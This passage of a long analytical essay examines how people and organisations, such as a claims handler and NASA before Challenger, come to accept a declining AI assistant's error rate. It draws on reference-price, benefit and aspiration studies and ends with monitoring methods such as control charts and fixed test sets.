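| Daily users | 52% | 64% | 96% |

Perceived reliability rose between the first two surveys and then levelled off, while daily use kept growing. Participation was voluntary, some people left between surveys while others joined, and the share of students rose from 43% to 61%. If the respondents had stayed the same, most of the change in their trust would have happened within two or three months, and their habits would have kept changing after their opinions settled. The researchers ran no statistical tests. If the first and third surveys are treated as separate samples, the 0.8-point rise in perceived reliability has a margin of error of nearly 0.8 points, so the true rise could be anything from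 almost nothing to about 1.6 points.

Despite these problems, it is interesting that people came to rate AI as more reliable but their data as less safe with it. Growing comfort with AI in general would have raised both ratings, so the changes seem to have been specific to each question. This supports the earlier suggestion that one person can hold several baselines at once. An overall trust score averaging the two ratings would have shown almost no change.

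The study can't show whether the assistants deserved the higher reliability rating, because nobody tested their accuracy on the same tasks at each survey. It does compare people's belief in their solutions with their performance on problems of varying difficulty. The share of correct answers fell from 95% on the easiest problem to 48% on the hardest. On the hardest, the share of people who believed their solution was right exceeded the share who were right by about 35 percentage points. The two shares may not cover exactly the same people, because only those who had used ChatGPT for the problem were asked whether they believed their solution was right.

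With that reservation, about 82% still believed in a solution that was right less than half the time. Their confidence barely changed as the problems got harder, even though the error rate doubled several times over. If the handler is like them, moving from one-page reports to hospital files could leave her trusting the same assistant far too much within a single morning, before any running average had time to lag.

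## How trust differs from getting used to prices and incomes

The trust experiments lasted minutes or days, and the records of deployed assistants don't show how fast anyone's baseline moves. Economists have better data, because shops record the prices customers see and governments record the benefits they pay. Some of the lags economists have estimated are long enough to hide a slow decline. But these lags are how long people take to get used to a price or an income they already know, whereas a user has to find out how often her assistant is wrong.

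### The remembered price of peanut butter

Marketing researchers usually model a shopper's reference price, the price that seems normal to her, as a running average. Briesch, Krishnamurthi and colleagues, in *A Comparative Analysis of Reference Price Models*, write it as

new reference price = c · old reference price + (1 − c) · last price

where c is the share of the old reference price that survives each purchase. For peanut butter they estimated c at 0.47. If a shopper is used to $2.00 and finds the jar at $2.40, her reference price rises to 0.47 × $2.00 + 0.53 × $2.40, or about $2.21. After a second jar at $2.40 it is $2.31.

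The estimates come from the checkout records of American households. Combining each value of c with the average time between purchases gives a time constant in both purchases and weeks.

| Product | c | Weeks between purchases | Time constant in purchases | Time constant in weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toilet tissue | 0.65 | 5.2 | 2.3 | 12 |
| Ground coffee | 0.58 | 6.5 | 1.8 | 12 |
| Peanut butter | 0.47 | 8.7 | 1.3 | 12 |
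| Liquid detergent | 0.57 | 11.4 | 1.8 | 20 |

The first three products differ when we count purchases but agree when we count weeks, as we would expect if reference prices fade with calendar time rather than with use. The weather data left that question open. Detergent doesn't fit, since a 12-week time constant would make its c about 0.39. But detergent is also the only product for which a quite different model did about as well. In that model, shoppers remember no prices and compare every brand with today's price of the brand they last bought. Four products are too few to settle the question.

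Shoppers seem to keep a separate reference price for each brand. A single reference price for the whole category explained their choices no better than using no reference price at all. A claims handler who uses two assistants may likewise have a separate baseline for each, so if one assistant got worse, the other would not seem better than usual.

Briesch and colleagues also tried a model that included the recent price trend. It usually predicted choices less well than the simple average. This is only weak evidence for the lag formula's assumption that people don't extrapolate, because the trend model used only the latest price, while the simple average used a whole price history.

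### Getting used to unemployment benefit

For incomes, the best estimate comes from Hungary. DellaVigna, Lindner and colleagues (2016), in *Reference-Dependent Job Search*, assume that unemployed people compare their income with a reference point, the average of what they received over the last N periods:

reference income = (sum of income in the last N periods) / N

Income below the reference point feels like a loss, and the larger the loss, the harder people look for work. Someone who has just lost a job therefore searches hard at first, then less as she gets used to living on benefits.

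A reform in November 2005 made it possible to estimate N. Under the old rules, the benefit stayed level for 270 days and then dropped. Under the new rules, it was higher for the first 90 days and lower for the next 180, while the total over 270 days stayed about the same for the people in the study. After day 270, payments were the same under both sets of rules. The next table uses invented daily benefits with this structure and sets N to 167 days.

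| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit, days 1–90 | 100 | 140 |
| Benefit, days 91–270 | 100 | 80 |
| Benefit after day 270 | 60 | 60 |
| Reference income on day 270 | 100 | 80 |
| Loss just after day 270 | 40 | 20 |
| Loss 60 days later | 26 | 13 |
| Loss 167 days later | 0 | 0 |

In the Hungarian records, people under the old rules, who had the bigger drop at day 270, found jobs at a higher rate for about three months after it, and then the two groups converged. If people cared only about present and future income, both groups would have searched equally hard after day 270. From the speed of the convergence and the rest of the pattern, DellaVigna and colleagues estimated N at 167 days. A reference point fixed at the old wage fitted the data poorly, as did one based on the income people had expected one period earlier.

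The estimate depends on the assumed shape of the average. When the researchers replaced equal weights with a running average that gave recent income more weight, its half-life was 35 days. Income in that baseline is on average about seven weeks old, compared with twelve weeks under equal weights. The running average fitted slightly better, but only on the assumption that people care extremely little about the future.

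Nobody asked the job seekers what income they regarded as normal, so other explanations remain possible. A conventional model fitted even better when it allowed some people to be extremely sensitive to benefits, but it implied that a 10% rise in the final welfare payment would make those people stop looking for work, and it predicted the effects of an earlier reform poorly. People may also have learned over time that jobs were harder to find than they had thought. In that case, part of the effect would be a change in belief rather than adaptation to a lower income. The researchers could not estimate a model of such learning.

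### A target that moves within one shift

Taxi drivers adapt far faster. Thakral and Tô (2021), in *Daily Labor Supply and Adaptive Reference Points*, studied nearly all the taxi trips in New York City in 2013. Under an old theory, drivers work towards a daily earnings target and go home when they reach it, so an extra $26 should have the same effect whenever in the day they earn it.

For a driver who had worked eight and a half hours, an extra $26 earned in the latest hour raised the chance of stopping from 13.2% to about 14.6%. The same amount earned in the first four hours had little or no effect. Thakral and Tô conclude that a driver's earnings target moves during the day. After a good morning, the driver comes to regard the higher total as normal, so by the afternoon it no longer feels like a gain. They estimate that the target adjusts to about 40% of an earnings surprise within an hour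 and 90% within four hours, a time constant of about two hours.

The pattern was similar throughout the shift, which counts against the explanation that drivers stop because a profitable hour is tiring. A good hour also predicted more good earnings to come, so an expectation that business would fall off does not explain the pattern well either.

In this model, the driver's forecast of the day's earnings changes immediately after each trip, and only the target lags. Similarly, the handler may know by Tuesday that the assistant has got worse but still judge it by last month's standard.

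Drivers may adapt in hours and job seekers in months because people adapt over a certain number of events. Two hours is about half a dozen taxi trips, and the grocery time constants are one to three purchases. But if the handler's standard moved after half a dozen answers, it would move several times a day. The relevant event for her may be a finished week or a monthly report, but we can't tell which from these studies. Thakral and Tô also mention research on people who move to another city. At first, what these people will pay for housing reflects prices in the city they left, but those who move again within a year largely correct for this.

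### When the first price counts most

A running average gives the oldest experience the least weight, and there is direct evidence against this. Baucells, Weber and Welfens (2007), in *Reference Point Formation Over Time*, showed 55 students a series of share-price histories. For each one, the students imagined having bought the share at the first price and named the selling price that would make them neither happy nor unhappy. On average, the first price had about 50% of the weight in their answers, the current price 30%, and all the prices in between 20%. The published version, *Reference-Point Formation and Updating* (2011), concludes that reference prices "are not recursive", meaning that people don't simply adjust their previous reference price with each new price.

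Sixteen students mainly used the purchase price, eight the current price, and most of the others a mixture. The students judged short histories within one session, so they had no time to forget the purchase price, as they might over six months.

These baselines have very different consequences for the handler. Suppose she always knows the assistant's current error rate, which climbs from 2% to 8% over six months, and objects when it is three percentage points above her baseline.

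| Source of the baseline | Time constant or rule | Gap at the end of June |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi drivers | 2 working hours | 0.01 points |
| Job seekers, running average | 50 days | 1.6 points |
| Shoppers, first three products | 12 weeks | 2.4 points |
| Job seekers, equal weights | Last 167 days | 2.7 points |
| Shoppers, detergent | 20 weeks | 3.4 points |
| Students judging shares | First 50%, current 30%, rest 20% | 3.6 points |

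With the first four baselines, she never objects, however long the decline continues. With the students' baseline, the gap is always 60% of the total decline, so it reaches three points after five months and keeps growing. A user who still remembers the week she chose the assistant is in this position. The prediction therefore depends at least as much on whether she keeps her first impression as on the exact time constant.

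### Gains become normal sooner than losses

The direction of a change also matters. In *Reference Point Adaptation*, Arkes, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2006) asked students to imagine they had bought a share for $30. For some, it rose to $36 the next month, and for others it fell to $24. The students then said what price the following month would make them just as happy, or just as sad, as the first change had.

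If a student's reference point had stayed at $30, she would name $36 again. If it had moved to $36, she would need $42 to get the same pleasure. The average answer was $40.24, so the reference point had risen by $4.24, or 71% of the gain. After the fall, the average answer was $21.49, so the reference point had dropped by $2.51, or 42% of the loss.

The difference was smaller when real money was at stake. A hundred students stated the lowest price at which they would sell a share whose next move depended on a coin flip. Arkes and colleagues calculated from these prices that the reference point had moved by $5.93 after a $6 gain and by $5.34 after a $6 loss. They assumed that people's sensitivity to gains and losses diminishes much more strongly as these get larger than is usually assumed, so the direction of the result is more reliable than the amounts.

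In a follow-up, *A Cross-Cultural Study of Reference Point Adaptation* (2008), Arkes, Hirshleifer and colleagues put similar questions to 249 students in China, Korea and the United States. Reference points moved further in the Asian groups, but students in all three countries adapted more to gains than to losses. Across the whole sample, the average shift was $5.33 after a $6 gain and $3.67 after a $6 loss. Baucells and colleagues found the same asymmetry with their price histories.

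Arkes and colleagues favour the explanation that people find it pleasant to bank a gain and start afresh, but painful to write off a loss. If the handler is like the students in the first experiment, an improvement will soon seem normal to her, while a deterioration will keep bothering her. After a sudden rise in the error rate from 2% to 8%, her standard would reach 4.5% if it moved 42% of the way, and 6.2% if she adapted to losses as readily as to gains.

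This asymmetry differs from the one in the trust experiments, where a failure lowered trust more than a success raised it. Trust includes a belief about what the machine will do next, but the coin flip ruled out differences in belief, because everybody knew the share was equally likely to go up or down. The difference was in the level with which people compared a known outcome.

The two asymmetries therefore don't cancel out. As an assistant gets worse, the handler's expectations fall quickly in response to the mistakes she notices, but her standard falls slowly, so she notices a growing shortfall and is likely to object. As an assistant improves, her expectations recover slowly, and any improvement she recognises soon becomes the new minimum. On this account, people should give little credit for an improvement and complain readily about a visible decline. The second prediction is the opposite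 of what the adaptation hypothesis needs.

Researchers could ask about assistants the same kind of question they have asked about shares. They could tell users that mistakes rose last month from 2 to 5 in every 100 answers, then ask how many mistakes per 100 this month would disappoint them as much as last month's 5. A reply of 5 would mean that the users' standard was still 2, and a reply of 8 would mean that it had risen all the way to 5. Because the question states the error rates, replies would not depend on what users believed about their own assistant.

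### From known incomes to uncertain error rates

Because the job seekers knew their benefits and the drivers knew their fares, the income studies estimate how slowly a standard adjusts to a known level. This corresponds to the lag in the handler's acceptance standard. Her over-trust comes from a separate lag in the quality she expects, and the two lags respond differently to the conditions in which people use an assistant.

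A shopper can read a price off the label, yet in a survey that Briesch and colleagues cite, 21% of supermarket shoppers couldn't offer any estimate of what they had paid. An assistant's error rate has no label, so the handler has to infer it from rare mistakes, and her expectations take longer to catch up. A running average needs a time constant of about 400 checked answers to keep an estimate of a 2% error rate typically within half a percentage point of the truth. The handler gets through that many in four weeks, but a colleague who asks five questions a week would take a year and a half, so the colleague's estimate must be either very slow to adjust or very unreliable.

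A benefit cut also hurts at once, because there is less money for that week's shopping. A wrong surgery date has no effect on the handler on the day she sends the letter. The later she hears of the mistake, the later her expectations adjust, and if she never hears, her trust stops depending on quality, as it did in the experiments without feedback. Undetected mistakes also leave her standard unchanged, so if an audit in June revealed all of them together, she would judge them by January's standard and probably be appalled.

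The job seekers lost their own income, but in many cases an assistant's error harms somebody other than its user. A wrong letter, for example, may harm the claimant far more than the handler. If people resist writing off a loss because it hurts, the handler may resist less when the loss is not hers, and her standard may drop sooner. That would shorten the second lag, though the share experiments can't confirm this because every loss in them fell on the participant. The claimant may receive only one such letter, with no chance to get used to bad ones. Claimants' complaints should therefore be as sharp in June as in January, and each one can interrupt the handler's adaptation.

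The supplier of an assistant can also change it without telling anyone. Hungary's government announced its reform five months in advance, and job seekers could find out when their benefits would fall. Under the old rules, they began to find work at a higher rate in the weeks before the drop at day 270. A user can't prepare for an unannounced decline, and she goes on counting the old version's answers as evidence about the new one, so her expectations take longer to catch up.

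An announcement would shorten the lag in the handler's belief, but it might also shorten the lag in her reference point. In one version of the questionnaire, Arkes and colleagues had students imagine selling the share after the first price change and buying it back at the same price. This left their investment unchanged, yet the average movement of the reference point rose from $3.37 to $4.52, apparently because the sale closed the old mental account. News that a different model has replaced January's assistant could have a similar effect, correcting the handler's belief while making it easier for her to stop comparing the new model with the old one. The evidence is mixed, because a forced sale reduced adaptation among the Asian participants.

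Finally, users can learn from one another. This matters little for grocery prices, which everyone can read on the same label, but it can almost eliminate the delay before people's expectations of an assistant match its current error rate. A hundred people with the handler's workload who pooled their error counts could recognise a rise in the error rate from 2% to 3% in about a day, instead of the fourteen weeks she would need alone.

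Online complaints differ from pooled counts because people post their worst answers and seldom mention how many good ones they received. A reader may therefore lose trust in an assistant that hasn't changed. Her trust then depends on the reports instead of an average of her own experience, and no time constant estimated from prices or incomes will describe it. Reports can also make her standard change more slowly. If a colleague keeps posting examples of the assistant's work from January, she can compare its current work with them long after her own memory of January has faded.

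## How organisations move their standards

An insurer has standards for errors, such as the share of faulty letters that a team leader will accept in a monthly sample. The hypothesis assumes that these standards follow recent results much as a person's baseline does. Management researchers have a nearly identical theory, but the history of the American space programme suggests a rather different mechanism.

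### Targets that follow results

In 1963 Richard Cyert and James March proposed that a firm sets its target, or aspiration level, from three things: its previous target, its recent performance and the performance of comparable firms. In symbols,

A(t) = a₁·A(t−1) + a₂·P(t−1) + a₃·C(t−1), where a₁ + a₂ + a₃ = 1

A is the target, P is the firm's own performance and C is its peers' performance. Luo and Shinkle (2024) describe the weights as the amount of attention each reference point gets.

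If a firm ignores its peers, a₃ is zero and the equation becomes the running average used for individuals, in which the target moves a fraction a₂ of the way towards the latest result. In the theory, managers who meet their target also tend to carry on as before, while those who miss it search for ways to improve. Levinthal and March (1981), in *A model of adaptive organizational search*, developed this link between disappointing results and search.

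Comparison with competitors can stop an insurer's standard from falling all the way to its current performance. Suppose 8% of the insurer's letters are now faulty and the rate stays there. Each new standard gives a weight of 0.6 to the old standard, 0.2 to the insurer's own results and 0.2 to its competitors' results. If the competitors remain at 2%, the insurer's standard settles at 5%, and its managers still regard 8% as a failure. If the competitors use the same assistant and their error rates have also risen to 8%, the standard settles at 8%. Comparison with other firms therefore protects an insurer only if some of them don't use the same assistant.

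Tests with real targets are rare because firms seldom publish their targets. In *Aspiration Level Adaptation*, Lant (1992) studied groups that played the top management of simulated companies. She compared models of expectations with a model in which the new target depends on the old one and on the gap between the old target and actual performance. In *Aspiration-Level Adaptation in an American Financial Services Organization*, Mezias, Chen and Murphy (2002) report that her results supported the latter, and that they found the same two influences on targets in a real financial firm.

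The results of a later simulation were less tidy. In *Aspiration Adaptation*, Sinha, Bromiley and Joseph analysed 336 simulated battery manufacturers, each run by a team of three to five MBA students for up to eight simulated years. The teams set a sales target every year. In the Cyert and March equation, the estimated weights were 1.31 on the previous year's sales, −0.21 on the previous target and −0.32 on the industry comparison, though the last was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The weights added up to 0.78, which was statistically significantly less than one.

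Of two teams with the same sales, the one that had aimed higher tended to aim lower the following year. The earlier target therefore had a negative weight, which is impossible in an average. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the rules of the game explain this, since a team that missed its target badly, or several times, went bankrupt. The exact weights are somewhat uncertain because the researchers calculated the industry comparison from each firm's own sales and the growth of the market, which makes the effect of the comparison hard to separate from that of the firm's sales. But the teams clearly had a reason to lower their targets that was unrelated to what seemed normal to them. A team leader who must write an explanation every time her sample exceeds the limit has a similar reason to ask for a higher limit.

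The studies also disagree about how long a firm's past affects its standards. In the bank branches that Mezias and colleagues studied, the old target had the greatest influence. Sinha and colleagues report an estimate by Greve in which peers get 80% of the weight and only a fifth of a firm's own historical baseline carries over each year. Greve inferred those weights from firms' behaviour, without seeing their targets. Sinha and colleagues suspect that the influences differ between settings. If so, there is no general time constant for organisations.

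A falling target isn't always a mistake. *Absolute, average-based, and rank-based aspirations* (Denrell, Zeijen and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which the target that led to the best long-run performance was lower in more turbulent environments.

### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

The best-documented case of a sliding standard ended on January 28, 1986, when the space shuttle Challenger broke apart and its crew of seven died. The shuttle's two booster rockets were built in segments, with a pair of rubber O-rings sealing each joint. Neither NASA nor its contractor, Morton Thiokol, had expected hot gas to touch these rings. The report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident describes what happened when the gas reached them.

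| Flight | What engineers found afterwards | Why flights continued |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | The first erosion of a primary ring in flight, 0.053 inches deep | The top-level review for the next flight did not hear of it |
| February 1984 | Erosion in two joints | The calculated maximum was 0.090 inches, and a ring with 0.095 inches of simulated erosion had sealed in a test |
| January 1985 | Hot gas past a primary ring, and heat damage to the secondary ring behind it | Thiokol called the condition "not desirable but is acceptable" |
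| April 1985 | A primary ring in a nozzle joint that had never sealed, eroded by 0.171 inches, and erosion of its secondary ring | A leak test at higher pressure would show that later rings could seal |

After the last of these discoveries, Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, imposed a launch constraint, which formally marks a problem that must be dealt with before the shuttle flies. He then waived it for each of the next seven flights, the last of which was Challenger's. He testified that the constraint required his team to check whether the latest damage was "within our experience base". NASA (2021) later taught the case in the same terms, explaining that each worse performance, once accepted, became the new basis for calling a result normal.

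The sociologist Diane Vaughan named this process the normalisation of deviance. Her paper *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* describes a repeating sequence in which engineers treated each anomaly as an increased risk, analysed it, and then reclassified it as acceptable. They judged the next anomaly against the analysis they had used to accept the previous one.

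The engineers noticed the damage and measured it to a thousandth of an inch. Nothing in the record suggests that eroded rings had come to look undamaged to them. In the terms used for the claims handler, their estimate of quality stayed fairly accurate, but their acceptance standard moved. The case therefore only superficially resembles Helson's law applied to a committee.

The standard also moved in jumps. Eight weeks after the February 1984 flight, the top-level review approved the next launch and accepted the possibility of further erosion. NASA then asked for a study of the cause and received the final answer more than sixteen months later. A review board can bring a standard into line with recent results in a single decision, rather than gradually as a running average does.

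Precedent also differs from an average in that good results don't tighten it. Suppose the insurer's monthly samples contain 2%, 5%, 2%, 2%, 6% and 2% faulty letters. A running average that moves halfway towards each result ends at about 3.1%. A rule that accepts anything no worse than the worst result the firm has already survived ends at 6%, and would stay there even after ten years of perfect letters. The O-ring record fits the second rule better. The erosion of 1981 remained the deepest that anyone found in a joint between segments, and the several undamaged flights that followed didn't make the next erosion less acceptable.

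A rule of this kind should catch a steady decline, because each month is slightly worse than every month before it. At NASA it did catch new kinds of damage, but the flights continued because somebody produced a reason each time, and the reasons became weaker. The margin in 1984 was five thousandths of an inch, the difference between the deepest erosion Thiokol thought possible and the deepest it had tested. The erosion found in 1985 was almost twice the depth Thiokol had thought possible. NASA said the eroded ring had never sealed, so the calculation didn't apply to it.

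Damage also became more frequent, partly because of a safety measure. Technicians tested the seals by forcing air into the joints, which could blow holes in the protective putty and let hot gas through in flight. Before NASA raised the test pressure in the nozzle joints, 12% of flights had damage there. This rose to 56% after the first increase and 88% after the second. When asked whether they had known that higher pressure went with more damage, a Thiokol manager replied, "We realized that." That answer is hard to explain if people had merely become used to a slow change.

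### Schedules, reviews and a missing chart

Vaughan attributes the slide to three conditions. The booster engineers shared a belief that the risk was acceptable, and each safe return reinforced it. NASA had promised Congress cheap and frequent shuttle flights, so a long halt for tests was hard to justify. People outside this group relied on what the engineers told them. The shuttle had 60 million parts, and reviewers could challenge only the analyses they saw.

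The launch schedule makes it difficult to say how much adaptation contributed. By the Presidential Commission's list, NASA launched four shuttles in 1983, five in 1984 and nine in 1985, so the pressure to fly grew in the same years as the O-ring damage. A standard that fell under a tight schedule while quality stayed level could help separate the two, but the O-ring history doesn't provide one. Vaughan mentions in *System Effects* that NASA always halted flights for faults that plainly threatened the vehicle, such as a cracked fuel duct. Schedule pressure alone would not explain that selectivity, and it seems to have mattered most where the evidence was ambiguous.

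She also thinks the pace of change mattered. Damage came and went from flight to flight, and each incident seemed to have its own local cause. She argues that if the damage had appeared all at once, the signal would have been strong enough to challenge the engineers' belief. This is what the adaptation hypothesis predicts about ramps and steps, but it is a counterfactual judgment based on a single organisation.

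On the eve of the Challenger launch, Thiokol's engineers worried that cold would stiffen the O-rings, but they felt they lacked the data to prove it. The data were already on file, and a chart of the whole flight history could have supplied the missing signal. Before Challenger, whose joints were at about 31°F, four shuttles had flown with joints colder than 65°F. All four had heat damage or erosion in a joint between segments, compared with only three of the other nineteen flights with recovered boosters. If temperature made no difference, all four cold flights would fall among the seven damaged ones about once in 250 times. The cold flights all came after NASA had raised the leak-test pressure, which might have skewed the comparison, but among the fifteen flights after that change, damage still occurred on all four cold flights and only two of the eleven warmer ones.

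Reviewers checked whether the latest flight fell within past experience, but no one compared all the flights to look for a pattern until after the accident. An insurer whose monthly report compares June only with May can miss a longer pattern in the same way.

Standards can also slide without anyone changing a number. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, the physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Presidential Commission, found that flight reviews developed a "gradually decreasing strictness". His clearest example concerns the turbine blades in the main engines. Originally, NASA could certify an engine for a given running time only if two sample engines had run twice that long without failure. The rule then covered individual components instead of whole engines. When blades cracked after as little as 1,375 seconds of full-power running, NASA made 1,375 seconds the limit,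 although the old factor of two would have given about 690. Finally, only a completely broken blade counted as a failure, and by that definition no engine had ever failed.

When certifying the space shuttle's main engines, NASA came to count a turbine blade as failed only if it fractured, not if it cracked. Feynman granted that cracks might grow slowly enough for this to be safe, but the new definition let NASA claim throughout that it had never abandoned its criteria. An insurer that uses an AI assistant could do the same with a 2% limit on "mistakes that matter". In January it might count every wrong date of surgery towards the limit, and by June only those that claimants complained about.

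### Adaptation or choice?

Vaughan concludes that the accident was a mistake rather than misconduct, because managers followed NASA's rules and believed that the boosters were safe enough. Allinson (1998) rejects this in *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto*, arguing that people made choices for which they were responsible and that calling the result a mistake hides that. He points out that Vaughan's own book describes senior officials deliberately weakening the internal safety system. On the night before the launch, Thiokol's engineers recommended against flying. In the discussion that followed, they had to prove that a launch would be unsafe, although those who wanted to launch should have had to prove it safe. Four Thiokol managers then overruled the engineers.

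Allinson is more convincing about that night than about the preceding years. Vaughan argues that circumstances shaped what seemed reasonable to managers, but Allinson treats her as a determinist who regards them as parts of a machine. She reports that all but one of the contractor's engineers expected more damage to the boosters but not a catastrophe. Some of Allinson's scorn also depends on hindsight.

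His criticism still exposes a weakness in the analogy between organisations and individuals. Some people at NASA and Thiokol never adapted. In 1977 the NASA engineer Leon Ray called it unacceptable to leave the joint unchanged. At the end of July 1985 the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned his vice president in writing that a failure could kill people. The official standard moved even though theirs did not. An organisation's standard depends on whose judgment counts, so it isn't the average of its members' baselines. A claims handler could find June's letters appalling and still work for an insurer that officially regards them as normal.

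### What makes organisations slower or faster

A written threshold doesn't fade with time, so it should make an organisation slower to adapt than a person. NASA's rules required backup systems that would let the shuttle survive a failure, but in 1982 managers at its Marshall centre finally accepted that the second O-ring could not be relied on as a backup. NASA waived the requirement in March 1983, less than a week before the next launch. Long afterwards, several documents at Marshall and Thiokol still listed the joint as having a working backup. A written limit therefore doesn't guarantee that a standard will hold, but a waiver at least leaves a signed and dated record, unlike a change in somebody's perception.

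New staff haven't grown used to the decline, but they didn't see the work in January either, and they learn what is acceptable from the people already there. If 3% of an office's staff leave each month, 83% of those who worked there in January remain at the end of June, but only 16% remain after five years. Turnover therefore has little influence on drift over half a year, but over several years it greatly affects whether anyone remembers how good the work used to be. Replacing the people in charge doesn't reset a standard by itself. After Challenger, the managers responsible for the decisions were transferred or retired early. Seventeen years later, NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, because of a foam strike. Foam had been striking shuttles for years, and NASA's managers had come to accept that too.

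An organisation that pools reports can learn faster than any of its members, provided that the reports reach the people who need them. The Marshall centre never gave the space shuttle's 1981 O-ring erosion a number in its problem-tracking system, and NASA's senior managers apparently didn't know about the launch constraint of 1985. Summaries for busy managers also leave things out. In an insurance office, ten handlers might each dismiss one odd letter a week without anyone noticing that there were ten.

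Outside auditors apply a standard that hasn't moved with the organisation's own. NASA's external safety panel was independent, but Vaughan notes that it inspected too seldom. The agency's internal safety offices were always present but depended for money on the activities they oversaw, even after the reforms that followed Challenger. Frequency matters a great deal for drift because a yearly audit finds a problem six months after it starts, on average, and by then an error rate rising by one point a month is six points higher.

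Incentives can work against all of these. The student teams lowered their targets when missing them was dangerous. Similarly, a handler whose bonus depends on a low error count has a reason not to report a wrong letter, whether or not she corrects it. Her manager's figures would then show fewer errors while the assistant was making more.

### A baseline that stays and one that moves

Firms that monitor quality often use a control chart, which the American physicist Walter Shewhart devised in the 1920s. An inspector plots the number of faults in each sample and draws a limit that chance alone would rarely cross. For samples of n items and a baseline of m faults per sample, the usual upper limit is

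m + 3·√(m(1 − m/n))

Suppose the insurer checks 400 randomly chosen letters a month. In the previous year 2% were faulty, so m is 8 and the limit is 16.4. An alarm is set off by 17 or more faulty letters in a month. If the rate stayed at 2%, a false alarm would occur about once in 300 months.

Suppose the error rate rises from 2% at the start of January to 8% at the end of June. One chart compares each month with last year's baseline, and a second compares it with the preceding month. Because chance affects both months, the second chart gives an alarm only when they differ by more than three standard errors. The table assumes that each month has exactly the expected number of faulty letters.

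| Month | Faulty letters in 400 | Alarm at, frozen baseline | Alarm at, refitted baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 10 | 17 | 25 |
| February | 14 | 17 | 29 |
| March | 18 | 17 | 35 |
| April | 22 | 17 | 41 |
| May | 26 | 17 | 46 |
| June | 30 | 17 | 52 |

The frozen chart gives an alarm in March. Real samples vary, but its chance of giving an alarm is about 72% by the end of March and 97% by the end of April. The refitted chart has only about a 5% chance of giving one over the half-year. By June, it would not give an alarm even at 51 faulty letters, nearly 13% of the sample.

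Here a line in a spreadsheet causes the standard to slide. The length of the baseline window acts as the organisation's time constant, except that somebody chose it and can look it up. If the chart took its baseline from the previous twelve months instead of the previous month, the expected counts would again cross the limit in March, because nine or ten good months would still keep the average low.

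A frozen baseline can stop fitting when the work changes. If the office starts to handle forty-page hospital files, the chart may give alarms every month until people ignore them. The insurer could keep separate charts for short reports and long files. If it has to refit a baseline, it could leave the old line on the chart beside the new one and record who moved it and why. NASA's reviews had much of that paperwork but didn't show the old line.

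### The cost of keeping January in view

A fixed test set gives the cleanest comparison over time. The insurer could choose 400 old requests, agree on the right answer to each, and give the same requests to the assistant every month. Preparing the answers would take about 133 hours at twenty minutes per request, but the insurer would only have to do it once. Facts such as dates and diagnoses are easy to mark because a program can compare them, but judging whether a letter is clear takes much more work.

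Using the same requests each time also makes small declines easier to detect. Suppose mistakes rise from 8 to 16 in 400 letters. If the two sets of letters are separate random samples, chance would produce an increase that large about one time in twenty. If the requests are identical, and eight answers that were right are now wrong while none has improved, that chance is one in 256. In practice, an assistant's answers vary from run to run, so a few would change in each direction and the advantage would be smaller.

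A frozen test measures performance only on the requests it contains. If users bring harder tasks, the scores stay level while the assistant's work gets worse. The test can also miss a fault that affects only some servers or settings, much as Anthropic's evaluations missed the faults that its users encountered in 2025.

Regular sampling of real letters covers those cases but takes more time. At ten minutes a letter, checking 400 letters a month takes 67 hours, about two fifths of a full-time job. For an office of ten handlers with 100 requests a week each, the sample is about 9% of the output. The reviewers' idea of a mistake may also shift as mistakes become more common. The insurer could test for this by mixing in 40 letters that the same people marked in January, without saying which they are. If the reviewers found ten of those letters faulty then and only six now, that would suggest they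 had become more lenient. The extra check adds less than seven hours a month.

Neither method shows how many mistakes the handlers catch. To measure this, the insurer could plant some, as Anthropic did when it slipped a dangerous command into a series of permission requests. Suppose it plants 50 wrong details in a month and the handlers catch 30. Their catch rate is then about 60%, give or take 14 percentage points. If they report mistakes in 3% of ordinary letters, the true rate is probably about 5%, but could be anywhere from 4% to 6.5%. This assumes that planted mistakes are as hard to spot as real ones, which is difficult to arrange because people can only plant mistakes they can think of.

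Planting mistakes also puts claimants at risk, since someone has to remove any that handlers miss before the letter goes out. If the assistant's real error rate is 2%, planting fifty mistakes among roughly 4,300 letters raises the rate handlers see to more than 3%. Handlers who don't know about the test will trust the assistant less than it deserves and may check more carefully than usual, which would inflate the measured catch rate. Planting only ten mistakes would affect them less, but the margin of error would be about 30 percentage points.
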